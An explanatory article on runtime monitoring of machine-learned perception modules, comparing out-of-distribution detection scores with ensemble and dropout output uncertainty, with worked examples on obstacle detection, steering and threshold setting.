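# Combining out-of-distribution detection with a model's own output uncertainty

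## What are the two signals, and why look at both?

Driver-assistance systems, aircraft landing aids and medical diagnosis tools contain modules that engineers trained on examples instead of programming rule by rule. A module is one part of a larger system, such as the object detector that gives a car's planning software the positions of other vehicles. A trained module returns an answer for every input, even when that answer is wrong, and the rest of the system usually cannot check it immediately. Runtime monitoring is the attempt to estimate, while the system operates, how far a module's current answer can be trusted.

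Evidence for that estimate can come from the input and from the module's own predictions. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Nobody can determine this directly from an image, but many methods compute an unfamiliarity score, which rises as an input looks less like the training data. The spread of the module's predictions, or their lack of confidence, is the output uncertainty, which engineers often measure as a variance. Module uncertainty is the overall estimate of how far to trust the output, and it draws on both signals. When it is too high, the system uses a fallback, such as slowing down or asking a person.

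### One detector, four images

A camera-based detector might estimate the probability that there is an obstacle in the lane ahead. Its developers train five copies of the network, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and compare the five probabilities. The values in the table are invented. The variance of a yes/no answer is m(1 − m), where m is the mean of the five probabilities, so it cannot exceed 0.25. The unfamiliarity score runs from 0 to 1.

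| Image | Five probabilities of an obstacle | Variance of the answer | Unfamiliarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car in daylight | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Dark patch, either tar or debris | 0.50, 0.55, 0.45, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Overturned trailer | 0.95, 0.10, 0.80, 0.05, 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Fallen pane of mirrored glass | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

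The parked car is familiar and clear, and neither signal gives cause for concern. Dark patches are also familiar, but about half of the many in the training set were debris, so a probability near 0.5 is the best any of the networks can do. No training image resembles the trailer or the pane. The five networks' predictions differ widely for the trailer, but all five predict with high confidence that the lane is free when the image shows the pane, which reflects the road.

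A monitor that uses only output uncertainty flags the dark patch and the trailer but passes the pane. Changing the threshold would not help, because an empty road would produce the same five probabilities as the pane. A monitor that uses only the unfamiliarity score flags the pane but passes the dark patch, where the detector's answer is little better than a coin toss. Each monitor therefore has a miss, a case it should have flagged but did not. Flagging an image when either signal is high removes both misses but can add false alarms, which are flags on harmless cases. For example, the first snowfall of the year may look unfamiliar even though the detector handles it correctly.

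Both gaps occur in real image classifiers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate uncertainty about which label fits an input from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A network trained only to tell trucks from cars may confidently classify a dog as a truck, because that task doesn't require learning the features that distinguish dogs. Conversely, networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled images, produce highly uncertain predictions for photographs that show several objects, even though these photographs come from ImageNet itself.

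### What the variance of the output contains

The dark patch and the trailer have the same variance for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. According to *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for uncertainty methods, aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the true probability of every outcome were known. More examples of the same sort do not reduce it, but a new kind of measurement can (*JUCAL*, 2026). For example, a radar return might well show whether the dark patch has any height.

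The law of total variance separates the two parts. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, applied it to networks whose weights w, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, have a probability distribution instead of one fixed value. For an input x and a predicted quantity y,

Var(y|x) = E[Var(y|x,w)] + Var(E[y|x,w]).

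With its weights fixed, the network still predicts a spread of outcomes. The variance of that spread, averaged over all plausible weights, is the aleatoric part, E[Var(y|x,w)]. The variance of the mean prediction across those weights is the epistemic part, Var(E[y|x,w]). The two parts are named for how they respond to more data, which typically narrows the distribution over weights and so brings the means closer together, but doesn't reduce the noise in the outcomes.

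An ensemble approximates the distribution over weights with a few samples, here five networks. For a yes/no answer, a network that gives probability p has variance p(1 − p). The aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the networks, and the epistemic part is the variance of p. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) derives this form for each class separately. The total variance is 0.250 for both the trailer and the dark patch, but it splits into 0.117 aleatoric and 0.133 epistemic for the trailer, and 0.249 and 0.001 for the dark patch. Developers who want a better detector should therefore collect pictures of trailers, since more pictures of dark patches would barely improve it.

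The split doesn't help with the pane, because the epistemic part is only 0.00004. The law is an exact identity, but it describes only the predictions of these networks, so both terms are small if the networks all confidently make the same mistake. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) describes the pattern people hope for: networks agree on familiar inputs, share doubt where classes overlap, and disagree on inputs unlike the training data. That pattern leaves out confident agreement on an unfamiliar input, which also happens. In *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), networks estimated gravitational acceleration. When the true value rose above the training range, their estimates stayed near the top of that range, and the epistemic uncertainty was much smaller than the error.

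Li and colleagues also consider the limit of infinite familiar data, where the distribution over weights collapses to a point and epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, even for unfamiliar inputs. Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot measure unfamiliarity, even when it is calculated perfectly. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, likewise call it misleading to suggest that epistemic uncertainty must rise with distance from the training data.

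The terms in the formula are less settled than they look. Suppose only two models remain plausible, one certain of an obstacle and the other certain of a free lane. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that remain plausible, as the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) observes. Variance is also a coarse summary because it uses "second moments alone," in the words of *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026). For example, one network might put an obstacle at either 20 or 40 meters with equal odds, while another predicts a bell curve around 30. Both means are 30 meters, so the epistemic variance is zero even though the predictions are quite different. Entropy-based measures detect the difference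 because they depend on the whole shape of a distribution.

### How an input becomes unfamiliar

Covariate shift changes how familiar content looks, while semantic shift introduces new content. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) treat the two as independent axes. Their example is a car's perception system that learned to recognize cars in daylight. Driving at night is a covariate shift because the categories are still familiar, though performance may drop. Encountering a bicycle is a semantic shift because the system has no category for it.

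Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list typical causes such as a blurred camera, more fog than the designers anticipated, gaps in data collection, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain. They count both new labels and changes in what an existing label means as semantic shift. A label's meaning can change without any change in the images. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, so a sign-reading module could become outdated without any fault in its training.

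Unfamiliar inputs also range from near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, to far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. For networks trained on ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues use close-up pictures of textures as one far-OOD test set. Their near-OOD sets include SSB-hard, a collection of categories that are not in ImageNet but are hard to tell apart from those that are.

### Three regions of input space

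A model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, illustrate this by marking three regions on a map of all the images a camera could deliver. The operational design domain contains the images that arise under the conditions the system was specified for, such as dry motorways in daylight. The training distribution covers the images that resemble the training data. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given model is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it as {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f is the model and Ω is an oracle that returns the right answer. The model scope depends on the weights, so two networks trained on the same data will generally have different scopes.

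Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the operational design domain on their map, since developers are supposed to collect data that represent the domain. But when they used LARD, a public dataset of runway images seen from approaching aircraft, only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images, about 64 percent, met their definition of the domain. They removed the others before training.

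Traffic signs illustrate the differences between the regions. For a car built for the European market, Hodge and colleagues place a Chinese sign outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign, present in only a few training images, lies inside the domain but in a part that the data barely cover. The network may also misclassify a familiar sign that it failed to learn because its developers tuned the training for the best overall score. Training lowers the average error over many examples but does not guarantee a correct answer on each one.

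The opposite case, a correct answer on an unfamiliar input, arises when the features that the task depends on survive the change. Guérin and colleagues brightened the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4 percent at brightness factor 2, 55.2 percent at factor 3 and 37.9 percent at factor 4. A monitor that rejected every picture at factor 2 as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. There is also no obvious factor at which the pictures stop being in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should be tested on whether it rejects wrong outputs, not on whether it rejects OOD inputs. A classifier cannot be right about an object from a class it lacks, because none of its labels is correct. The obstacle detector still can, since it can mark a trailer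 as an obstacle without having a name for it.

The two signals together can still miss some failures. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, point out that an image can be well inside the operational design domain and cause no disagreement in an ensemble while the network still fails to pick out the runway features it needs. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore asks for monitoring of a model's internal representation as well as its input and output.

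### How to score a monitor

Suppose the obstacle detector processes 1,000 images and is wrong on 100 of them. A monitor scores each image. The counts below are invented.

| Monitor's score | Detector wrong | Detector right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 90 |
| Medium | 30 | 270 |
| Low | 10 | 540 |

If the monitor flags only high scores, it flags 150 images. Precision is the share of flagged images on which the detector was wrong, 60/150 or 40 percent. Recall is the share of the detector's errors that the monitor flagged, 60/100 or 60 percent. There are 40 misses and 90 false alarms. (Precision and recall can also describe the detector itself, with obstacles in place of errors, and papers on monitoring often report both pairs.)

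Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the module's output, here 850/1,000 or 85 percent. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted inputs, 40/850 or 4.7 percent, compared with 10 percent with no monitor. If the monitor flags medium scores as well, recall rises to 90 percent and selective risk falls to 1.8 percent, but precision drops to 20 percent and coverage to 55 percent. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which rejecting more inputs lowers both risk and coverage. Because selective risk leaves out the rejected inputs, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends dividing the undetected errors by all inputs, which gives 40/1,000 or 4.0 percent when the monitor flags only high scores.

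These figures all depend on a threshold, but the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The curve plots recall against the share of correct outputs flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output, counting ties as half. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. An error in the high band outranks 90 percent of the correct outputs and ties with the other 10 percent, which gives 0.95. The values for the medium and low bands are 0.75 and 0.30. Weighting these values by the share of errors in each band gives an AUROC of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.825.

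Even with a respectable AUROC, most alarms can be false. If correct outputs were ten times as common, with the same proportions in each band, the AUROC would remain 0.825, but precision at the strict threshold would fall from 40 percent to about 6. For this reason, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve when the cases of interest are rare, as they are on most roads.

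Research on OOD detection usually uses the AUROC to measure how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, rather than errors from correct predictions. A method can be better at one of these tasks than the other. In the ImageNet benchmark of Hofman and colleagues, a plain single network was highly competitive at choosing which predictions to reject, but ensembles clearly beat it at recognizing far-OOD images. On runway images, the simple unfamiliarity monitor of Dario and colleagues rejected 19 percent of an ordinary test set. By their figures, the detector was wrong on 21 percent of the rejected images and 20 percent of the accepted ones.

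A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, nine in ten of the images to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 should contain an obstacle. Calibration describes a whole set of predictions, and Kläs stresses that no one can check a single uncertainty estimate by itself. A detector that is very well calibrated on familiar roads can still assign the pane of glass a 0.02 probability of being an obstacle.

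Recall on unfamiliar inputs is the hardest of these quantities to measure. Developers have plenty of familiar data for measuring false alarms, but they have no representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that they can therefore rank advanced detectors on chosen datasets but cannot state what fraction of unfamiliar inputs any of them will catch on the road.

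## How is each signal computed?

Some published scores for unfamiliarity or output uncertainty rise when an input is familiar, and others fall. Reversing the sign of the first kind makes all the scores rise with doubt.

### Statistics of the image

The simplest unfamiliarity scores need no neural network. Engineers choose a few properties of an image, measure them on all the training images and check whether a new image falls within the usual range. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues chose four properties, each of which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1:

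- Brightness is the mean gray value divided by 255.
- Saturation is the mean of the color-saturation channel divided by 255.
- Entropy is −(1/8) Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with gray value i.
- Edge amount is the share of pixels that exceed a fixed level after a filter that responds to sudden changes in brightness.

Entropy is 0 if every pixel has the same gray value and 1 if all 256 gray values are equally common, so fog tends to lower it. Blur mainly reduces the edge amount.

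Dario and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to the training values of each property. Its density is proportional to v^(a−1)(1 − v)^(b−1), where a and b determine its peak and width. Quantiles of the fitted distribution set a range that leaves out the most extreme values, for example 1 percent, and the monitor flags an image if any property is out of range. Checking four properties produces more false alarms than checking one. If each check flags 1 percent of familiar images and the properties vary independently, together they flag 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent.

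Checking each number against its own limits also misses odd combinations. If the bright training images are all colorful, a bright gray image is unusual even though its brightness and saturation are each within range. More importantly, the four numbers capture little of an image's content, so an overturned trailer in ordinary daylight can have ordinary values for all of them. Dario and colleagues accept this limitation and note that detecting new content requires methods complex enough to interpret the image.

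### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. An encoder f produces the code and a decoder g produces the reconstruction x′ = g(f(x)). Because the code is much shorter than the image, the network cannot simply copy its input and has to exploit regularities in the training images. An image without those regularities should come out worse. For an image of width W and height H with C color channels, the score is the mean squared difference per pixel value:

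d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) Σ (x[c,i,j] − x′[c,i,j])².

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) introduces SelfOracle, a monitor that applies this idea to cars in a driving simulator. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues trained it on images from normal laps and tried four kinds of autoencoder that each rebuild a single frame. A fifth network predicted the current frame from the frames before it, so its error also reflects unusual motion. SelfOracle compares the threshold with the average error over the last k frames rather than the latest error, because one odd frame hardly affects how a car drives.

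The autoencoder receives no information about what the driving network does. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) notes that the two networks share only their training set. A badly trained driving network can therefore steer the car off a sunny, familiar road while the reconstruction error stays low.

### Scores from generative models

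A generative model learns the distribution of the training images themselves. One type, the continuous normalizing flow, learns a velocity field v that gradually turns random noise into images. The process is reversible, so running it backwards turns an image x into a noise vector z with as many entries as the image has pixel values. Training aims to make familiar images correspond to independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The log-likelihood of an image is

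log p(x) = log N(z; 0, I) − ∫ ∇·v(xₜ, t) dt,

with the integral running from noise (t = 0) to image (t = 1). The first term is the log density of the noise vector, and the integral corrects for how much the field stretches or compresses space along the way. The simplest score is −log p(x), which is high for improbable images.

High density is not the same as being a normal example, however. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. The density of the noise is highest at z = 0, but a random noise vector has a length close to √3,072, about 55, where the log density is lower by 3,072/2 = 1,536. An image that mapped to a point near zero could thus have a higher likelihood than almost any familiar image, although such images practically never occur. In practice, likelihood often does rank simple unfamiliar pictures above the training data. Typicality therefore measures the distance from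 the usual value in either direction:

T(x) = |−log p(x) − h|,

where h is the average of −log p over familiar images. Density of states estimation, or DoSE, extends this to three statistics: the log-likelihood and the two terms that make it up. It fits a smooth curve qⱼ to the familiar values of each statistic tⱼ and computes −Σ log qⱼ(tⱼ(x)), which is high when the values are rare.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, leave the likelihood aside and examine the noise vector directly. If the image is familiar, its D entries should look like D independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One image therefore supplies a sample of thousands of numbers, enough for a statistical test. Their method, SITN, uses two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic checks whether the entries have the right distribution:

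A = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))],

where z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ are the sorted entries and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A wrong mean, spread or shape makes A large. The other statistic checks for patterns among the entries:

C = (standard deviation of the power spectrum)/(mean of the power spectrum).

The power spectrum gives the strength of each frequency in z. For pure noise, C is about 1, but a pattern such as a checkerboard concentrates the power in a few frequencies and raises C.

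Each statistic is blind to something that the other detects. Doubling every entry of z leaves C unchanged, because the standard deviation and the mean of the spectrum grow by the same factor, but it raises A sharply. Rearranging the entries into a smooth gradient leaves A unchanged, because A sorts them anyway, but it raises C. SITN converts both into quantiles and takes the larger one:

S = max(F_A(A), F_C(C)),

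where F_A and F_C give the share of familiar images with an equal or lower value. A score of 0.99 means that at least one statistic is as high as in the top 1 percent of familiar images.

These tests depend on the quality of the flow. Bomatter and colleagues found that their network could not turn large patches of constant background into proper noise, even in familiar images, and some of those images received very high scores. Generative scores are also slow to compute. Likelihoods took an average of 0.36 seconds per image for 1,000 images of this small size on the group's hardware, though SITN needs only z, not the likelihood.

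### Distances in the module's own features

A classifier's inner layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features, e(x), from which the last layer computes the answer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far those features are from the nearest class of training images:

M(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c and Σ is the covariance of the features, which describes how they vary around those means. (Some versions estimate a separate Σ for each class.) The formula counts a deviation as large only if it is large compared with the usual variation in that direction. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis scores are 4/4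 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16. The same formula, with a single mean, can be applied to the four image statistics to detect odd combinations.

The Mahalanobis distance works best if each class forms one roughly elliptical cloud. The nearest-neighbor distance drops that assumption:

R(x) = ‖e(x) − e(x₍ₖ₎)‖,

where x₍ₖ₎ is the training image whose features are the k-th closest to those of x. It requires storing features of the training images and searching through them. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, describe a further difficulty in spaces with many dimensions, where a few training points become neighbors of a disproportionate number of others. An unfamiliar image can then seem deceptively close to familiar ones.

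The features can also come from a different network. An earlier driving monitor, DeepRoad, takes them from VGG19, a general-purpose image classifier, and reduces them to three dimensions. It then averages the input image's distances to the 100 nearest of 600 training images. For comparison, Stocco and colleagues rebuilt DeepRoad with 3,000 training images and averaged the distances to the 500 nearest. Because the features come from VGG19, the distance does not depend on how the driving network represents the scene.

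### The dispute over the name

Several of the best-known "OOD detection" scores are computed from the classifier's final layer. That layer produces one unbounded number per class, the logit ℓ_c, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities p_c = exp(ℓ_c)/Σ exp(ℓ_j). The maximum softmax probability gives the score 1 − max p_c. The energy score is −log Σ exp(ℓ_c), which also depends on the overall size of the logits. For example, the logits (5, 0, 0) and (10, 5, 5) both give a top probability of 0.987, so their softmax scores are equal, but their energies are −5.01 and −10.01. The higher energy of the first input indicates that it is less familiar.

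Dario and colleagues object to calling scores computed from a model's features or outputs OOD detection, because these scores reflect both the input and the model's interpretation of it. When such a score is high, it is unclear whether the image is strange or the model has misread an ordinary one. The researchers would reserve the term OOD monitoring for methods that examine only the input and perhaps data from other sensors, and they call the rest out-of-model-scope monitoring. Their example of out-of-model-scope monitoring collects the logits from correct runway detections, groups them, draws a box around each group and flags any detection whose logits fall outside every box.

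Li and colleagues distinguish doubt about an input's label from doubt about its origin, and they raise a related objection to logit scores. They extend it to feature distances, because an unfamiliar input can have nearly the same features as familiar ones. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) makes the same distinction for recordings of brain activity. It treats the softmax score as a measure of model uncertainty and uses SITN to detect unfamiliar recordings.

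Yang and colleagues show how the mixing happens and try to undo it. Let w be the last layer's weights for the predicted class. The features z (here the classifier's features, not the noise vector of a flow) split into two perpendicular parts:

z∥ = ((z·w)/‖w‖²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥.

Only z∥ affects the logit of the predicted class. An ordinary feature distance uses both z∥ and z⊥, so it mixes confidence with resemblance to the training data. Yang and colleagues measure resemblance from z⊥ alone, as the cosine of the angle between z⊥ and its average direction for training images of the predicted class. This reduces the mixing but does not remove it, because the classifier still produces the features and the predicted class still determines which average direction is used.

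When engineers combine a feature distance with a softmax score computed from the same features, an error in those features can make both look normal. Even after the split, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 between their two scores, which they describe as approximately independent. An autoencoder or a flow avoids this particular dependence but requires training and running another model.

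### Spread and doubt in the output

For a classifier, the cheapest output uncertainty is the entropy of its softmax probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c.

Entropy depends on every class's probability, while the maximum softmax probability depends only on the top one. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same top probability, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits.

With several networks, entropy splits in much the same way as variance. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions (the aleatoric part) plus their mutual information (the epistemic part, which comes from disagreement between the networks). For the overturned trailer, the five obstacle probabilities average 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The networks' entropies average 0.55 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.45. For the pane of mirrored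 glass, disagreement contributes less than 0.002 bits.

A steering network usually outputs one angle and no probabilities, so its uncertainty has to come from somewhere else. Monte Carlo dropout obtains it from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. If they leave it on, T passes over the same image give T slightly different angles y₁, …, y_T, with

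mean m = (1/T) Σ yₜ and variance V = (1/T) Σ (yₜ − m)².

Grewal and colleagues added dropout layers throughout DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, and tried dropout rates from 5 to 35 percent with 2 to 128 passes. They discarded networks with rates above 40 percent, which could not complete a lap in the simulator.

A deep ensemble replaces the T passes with N separately trained networks. The networks can differ in architecture, training settings or training sample, but Grewal and colleagues varied only the random starting values. Ensembles take more computation to train, but they aren't necessarily slower to run. On the group's test computer, five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, 32 dropout passes took 13.6, and SelfOracle took 12.8.

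Suppose five networks predict steering angles of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 degrees for a familiar bend. The mean is 4.0. The deviations are 0, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, and their squares add up to 0.10. Dividing by five gives a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 0.14 degrees. Many statistics packages divide by four instead, which makes every variance 1.25 times as large, but the same images exceed the threshold if it is scaled by the same factor. The table adds two unfamiliar images, also with invented numbers.

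| Image | Five predicted angles | Mean | Variance | Correct angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bend | 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 4.0 |
| Bend in heavy snow at night | 4, −2, 9, 1, −7 | 1.0 | 29.2 | 4.0 |
| Snow-covered bend beside a straight fence | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 15.0 |

The networks disagree on the night image, where the variance is more than a thousand times that of the familiar bend. On the fence image they agree almost perfectly, but all are wrong by more than 14 degrees. The edge of the road may have been the strongest line in every training image. Following the strongest line would then have worked throughout training, so all five networks could have learned to do it despite their different starting values, and would now follow the fence. The variance on the fence image is only a fifth of that on the familiar bend, so any threshold low enough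 to flag the fence image would also flag the bend.

Bomatter and colleagues found a similar problem with an ensemble of generative models, though they measured variance in likelihoods rather than steering angles. They trained five flows on CIFAR-10 photographs from different starting values and computed each flow's log-likelihood for new images. The variance across the five was not consistently higher for unfamiliar images of street-view house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. They suspect that this type of flow gives unusually stable likelihoods.

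A network can also predict a variance for itself. It then has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimizes

L = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²),

where y is the correct angle. Too small a variance makes the second term large whenever the prediction is off, while too large a variance raises the first term. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the best value is the average of (y − μ)² over inputs that the network cannot tell apart. The predicted variance is therefore large where human drivers steered differently in similar scenes. It needs only one pass, but for an unfamiliar image it is an extrapolation just as the angle is, and no training example has corrected it there.

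If every network in an ensemble predicts both a mean μₙ and a variance σₙ², the total is

V = (1/N) Σ σₙ² + (1/N) Σ (μₙ − m)²,

which is the law of total variance again. If the predicted variances for the familiar bend average 0.25, the total is 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27.

Variance is less suitable when a module forecasts several distinct futures, such as another car turning left or turning right. Such a module often outputs a mixture, p(y|x) = Σ πₖ N(y; μₖ, Σₖ), where πₖ is the probability of option k and the normal distribution describes where the car will be if that option comes true. The entropy of a mixture has no simple formula in general. A program can estimate it by drawing S positions yₛ from the forecast and averaging:

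H ≈ −(1/S) Σ log₂ p(yₛ|x).

Suppose the two options are equally likely and put the car 5 meters to the left or right, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. The variance is 0.25 + 25 = 25.25. The entropy is 1.05 bits for the position within an option plus 1 bit for the choice between them, or 2.05 bits. If the options lie 10 meters to either side, the variance rises to 100.25 but the entropy stays the same. Entropy reflects how many options there are and how vague each one is, while variance also reflects how far apart they are. A planner may care about either. The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the unit and can be negative, so it is meaningful only when compared with the entropy of other forecasts in the same unit.

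### Setting the threshold

None of these scores has a natural alarm threshold. Engineers lack a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, so they choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α and set the threshold at the score that a fraction α of familiar inputs exceeds. These familiar inputs should be held out from training, since a network may reconstruct or predict its training images unusually well.

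The direct method sorts the familiar scores. With 1,000 of them and α = 1 percent, the threshold lies just below the tenth-highest. The same list also turns a new score s into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of familiar scores ≥ s)/(n + 1).

If 4 of 999 familiar images score at least as high as the new one, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm when p ≤ α. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the familiar ones and all are drawn independently, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, averaged over possible samples of familiar images. The p-value describes how often a familiar image would look at least this strange, not the probability that the new image is familiar.

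A fitted curve can replace the sorted list. Stocco and colleagues assume that the errors of individual pixels are roughly normal, which makes the mean squared error follow approximately a Gamma distribution:

f(e) = (bᵃ/Γ(a)) e^(a−1) exp(−be).

The threshold for a false-alarm rate α is F⁻¹(1 − α), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted gamma distribution. For one autoencoder, the fitted parameters were a = 15 and b = 392. Taking b as a rate, the mean error is 15/392 = 0.038, and the thresholds for false-alarm rates of 5, 1 and 0.1 percent are about 0.056, 0.065 and 0.076. Averaging the error over several frames delays the alarm. For example, if the error jumps from 0.038 to 0.09, a five-frame average first exceeds the 1 percent threshold on the third frame with the higher error.

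A fitted curve can supply thresholds for very low rates. Grewal and colleagues tried nominal rates from 5 percent down to 0.001 percent, and a list of 1,000 scores cannot supply a threshold for one case in 100,000. But the fewest data points are available to check the curve in its far tail. Low rates matter because a camera takes so many pictures. At ten frames per second, a 1 percent rate per frame means an alarm about every ten seconds on average, though alarms may cluster because neighboring frames are similar. Grewal and colleagues therefore reduced each short window of driving to its highest score before fitting the Gamma distribution.

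The chosen false-alarm rate applies only to familiar conditions. Stocco and colleagues tested one autoencoder while the DAVE-2 model drove. In normal driving, they measured a rate of 4.2 percent when they had set it at 5 percent, and 0.3 percent when they had set it at 1 percent. In simulated rain, snow, fog and darkness, false alarms rose to 13.4 and 5.8 percent of the stretches in which no crash or departure from the road was imminent.

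A score that takes the maximum of several statistics needs an extra step. If two independent statistics each exceed their 99th percentile for 1 percent of familiar images, at least one of them does so for 1.99 percent. Bomatter and colleagues therefore divide the familiar data in two, use one half to turn A and C into quantiles, and use the other to find the distribution of the maximum. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n familiar images, the false-alarm rate is at most

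α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n).

This guarantee is loose for realistic samples. With 5,000 images and δ = 0.05, the added terms total about 14.6 percentage points, and reducing them to 1 point would take about 1.06 million images. Measured false-alarm rates are much closer to the target than the guarantee requires. With a target of 1 percent, Bomatter and Gouk's monitor had a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent on familiar brain recordings.

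The miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that score below the threshold, can't be calculated from familiar data alone because it depends on the distribution of unfamiliar inputs. Bomatter and colleagues therefore have to assume a distribution, and they choose one whose noise vectors are normal but have the wrong spread. In that case detection depends mainly on A, because C ignores scale. For other unfamiliar inputs, it could depend mainly on C.

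An example based on one by Li and colleagues shows that even a perfect model of the familiar data is not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The inputs −2 and 2 have the same likelihood and therefore the same score. If unfamiliar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, the value 2 is about 7 times as probable among them as among familiar inputs, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. If their mean is −2 instead, these ratios are swapped, and nothing in the familiar data indicates which mean is correct.

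A monitor can meet a 1 percent false-alarm target without using the input. If it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each image and raises an alarm when the number is below 0.01, it flags 1 percent of familiar images but misses 99 percent of unfamiliar ones.

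## When should a module reject its own output?

A monitor may compute two scores, but the system must either use the module's output or reject it. The simplest rules give each score its own threshold and combine the two alarms.

### Either alarm, or both

An OR rule rejects the output if either signal raises an alarm, while an AND rule rejects it only if both do. Of the four road images described at the beginning, OR rejects the output for the dark patch, the overturned trailer and the pane of mirrored glass. AND rejects it only for the trailer, so it accepts the output for the pane, where all five networks are confidently wrong.

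A module can reject an output when either its unfamiliarity score or its output uncertainty raises an alarm (OR), or only when both do (AND). OR misses an error only if both signals miss it, but it raises the false alarms of both. AND raises a false alarm only if both signals do, but it misses every error that either signal misses. The miss and false alarm rates of both rules depend on how much the two signals' alarms overlap.

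| Rule | Misses, if independent | Misses, possible range | False alarms, if independent | False alarms, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 12% | 0–30% | 9.75% | 5–10% |
| AND | 58% | 40–70% | 0.25% | 0–5% |

If the two signals miss mostly the same errors, OR's miss rate approaches 30 percent and the second signal adds little.

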